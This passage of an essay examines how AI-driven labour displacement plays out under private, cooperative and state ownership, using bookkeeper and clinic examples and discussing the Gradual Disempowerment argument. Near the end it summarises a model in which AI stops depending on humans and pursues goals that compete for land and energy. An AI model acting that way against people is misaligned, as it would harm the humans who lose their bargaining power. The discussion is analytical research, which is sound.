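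Another commenter replied that private ownership gives people a stronger motive to accumulate computing capital. Companies such as Microsoft and Google buy huge numbers of chips because they expect to keep the profits. A planned economy could spend 20 percent of its output on chips, but the officials who decided to do so might gain little more than any other citizen. The first commenter agreed that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but not enough to make the economic system the main issue. Lovely thought it significant that the leading AI laboratories were all corporations. He argued that a government also has to think about stability and popular support, which replacing workers could damage.

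Officials have stronger motives than the argument about motives implies, because they can gain power and promotion from a project they don't own. The Chinese state directs a great deal of investment, and the Soviet Union also invested heavily. Soviet planners found it easier to produce machines than to get factories to use them well. Private ownership may therefore matter less for building data centres than for reorganising offices around AI and laying off workers who are no longer needed.

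### Companies that workers own

*The Value Transferred By Machinery To The Product* (2012), a blog post about Marx's rule, mentions the workers of Ralahine, a cooperative farm in the west of Ireland that lasted from 1831 to 1833, who welcomed a reaping machine. English farm labourers had recently been smashing threshing machines, but nobody at Ralahine would lose their living to the reaper, and everyone would have less work at harvest. The cooperative collapsed when the landlord gambled away his money, so we don't know how its members would have dealt with decades of better machines.

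Worker ownership can prevent layoffs when AI takes over part of a firm's work, but it can't preserve the need for that labor. Suppose ten bookkeepers each earn $50,000 a year, and AI can do half their work for $50,000 a year. If they work for an ordinary firm, its owner can dismiss five of them and gain $200,000 a year. If they own the firm, all ten can stay, work half as many hours and take home $45,000 each.

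This works until their competitors cut prices. An ordinary firm with five bookkeepers and the AI has costs of $300,000, and competition may push its revenue down toward that figure. If the cooperative also has to charge $300,000, it has $250,000 left after paying for the AI, or $25,000 for each member. Owning the firm lets the members share the loss of work, so they all keep their jobs and their hourly pay. But their customers need only half as much of their labor, so each member earns half their old income.

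Real cooperatives often make a similar choice. The economists Ben Craig and John Pencavel studied plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest, some of them owned by their workers. When market conditions changed, the ordinary mills mostly changed how many people they employed, while the cooperatives mostly changed pay.

However, cooperatives may protect only their members. The appliance maker Fagor, which belonged to Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, went bankrupt in 2013. Other cooperatives in the group took on many of its members, and some members retired early. Employees of Fagor's foreign subsidiaries were not members and had no right to that help. A cooperative can also shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing members who retire, but this leaves fewer openings for young people looking for their first job.

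### Whether states would still serve people they didn't need

A planned economy or a welfare state could in principle support everyone whose work AI took over, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing so. They argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people to make them work. We may underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that didn't need people.

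Governments have needed people to pay taxes, so they have had reason to educate them and help them become productive. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or side with a rebellion. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing and fighting, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could last much longer.

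Kulveit and colleagues also think that fixing one problem can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents hunger, but citizens now rely on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. The companies can also spend some of their profits lobbying for lower payments.

AI could displace workers without private ownership. Governments would want AI because rival states were using it, it made administration cheaper, and AI officials would not take bribes or build their own power bases. A socialist government with AI soldiers and AI-run factories would need its citizens as little as a capitalist one would.

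The best evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it has a great deal of oil money and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. A LessWrong commenter asked Kulveit and colleagues for more concrete scenarios and more evidence of this kind.

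*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own capital, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. The few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies would have AI advisers. If those advisers were honest, they would warn these leaders before a disaster, and a group that small should be able to agree on how to avoid it. The essay therefore considers it more likely that a small group would gain extreme power. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better.

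For a clerk with no shares or political influence, it may make little difference whether a few people are still in charge or none are. Leaders can also lose real power while keeping it on paper. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend them. English kings noticed they were losing power, however, and Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

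Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition, which has often changed how societies use a technology. He also argues that people act on what they expect, as bank customers do when they rush to withdraw their money because they think the bank will fail. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or vote for restrictions years before AI can replace them.

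An early strike would also be more effective, because employers would still need the strikers. This weakens the suggestion that we can deal with the problem as it emerges, because by the time most people could see that governments no longer needed them, they would have fewer ways to influence those governments.

### What the economic system decides

The essay on Schneier's site uses the example of a doctor with an AI assistant. The AI could give the doctor more time to listen to each patient, or the practice's managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. According to the essay, market incentives decide which happens, not technology.

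That is right about what happens to the doctors, but technology decides whether one of them can do the work of five. Suppose each doctor earns $200,000 a year and the AI costs $100,000. Treating the same number of patients with one doctor then saves $700,000 a year, whoever runs the clinic:

| Who runs the clinic | Who decides how to use the AI | What happens to the other four doctors | Who gets the $700,000 |
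|---|---|---|---|
| A private owner | The owner | They lose their jobs | The owner, until competition lowers prices |
| A public health service | Officials and politicians | They move to other clinics if those are short of doctors | Taxpayers or other patients |
| The five doctors | The doctors | They stay, and all five work a fifth of their old hours | The doctors, until competition lowers prices |

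The economic system also affects how quickly AI displaces workers. A private owner who faces competition may have to use the AI within a year or two. A health ministry could wait ten years, by which time some of the doctors would have retired and fewer students would have trained for the disappearing jobs. It could also use the AI to shorten its waiting list or give every patient a longer appointment, which would keep all the doctors busy for years. If the ministry simply delayed using the AI, patients would wait longer for any benefits.

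But under all three arrangements, one doctor can now treat everyone the five used to treat. If AI learned to do the remaining doctor's work too, and patients didn't mind, the clinic would not need a doctor. A government could still pay all five to come in every day, much as Soviet factories had people work automated machines by hand, but their salaries would then depend on a political decision to keep paying them.

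The essay takes a hopeful view of such decisions and proposes higher taxes on profits, stronger enforcement of competition law and more public AI, such as Apertus, a model from Swiss universities and public research bodies. These measures could change who receives the income from AI and who controls it, but a public model can replace a clerk just as a private one can.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) is less hopeful. In its model, the gains from trade between humans and AI shrink to zero as AI stops depending on people. People are no worse off than before if AI can achieve its goals without taking what they have, but those goals may require the same land and energy. Laws could still keep people better off than they would be without AI, as long as the laws stayed in force after people lost their bargaining power.
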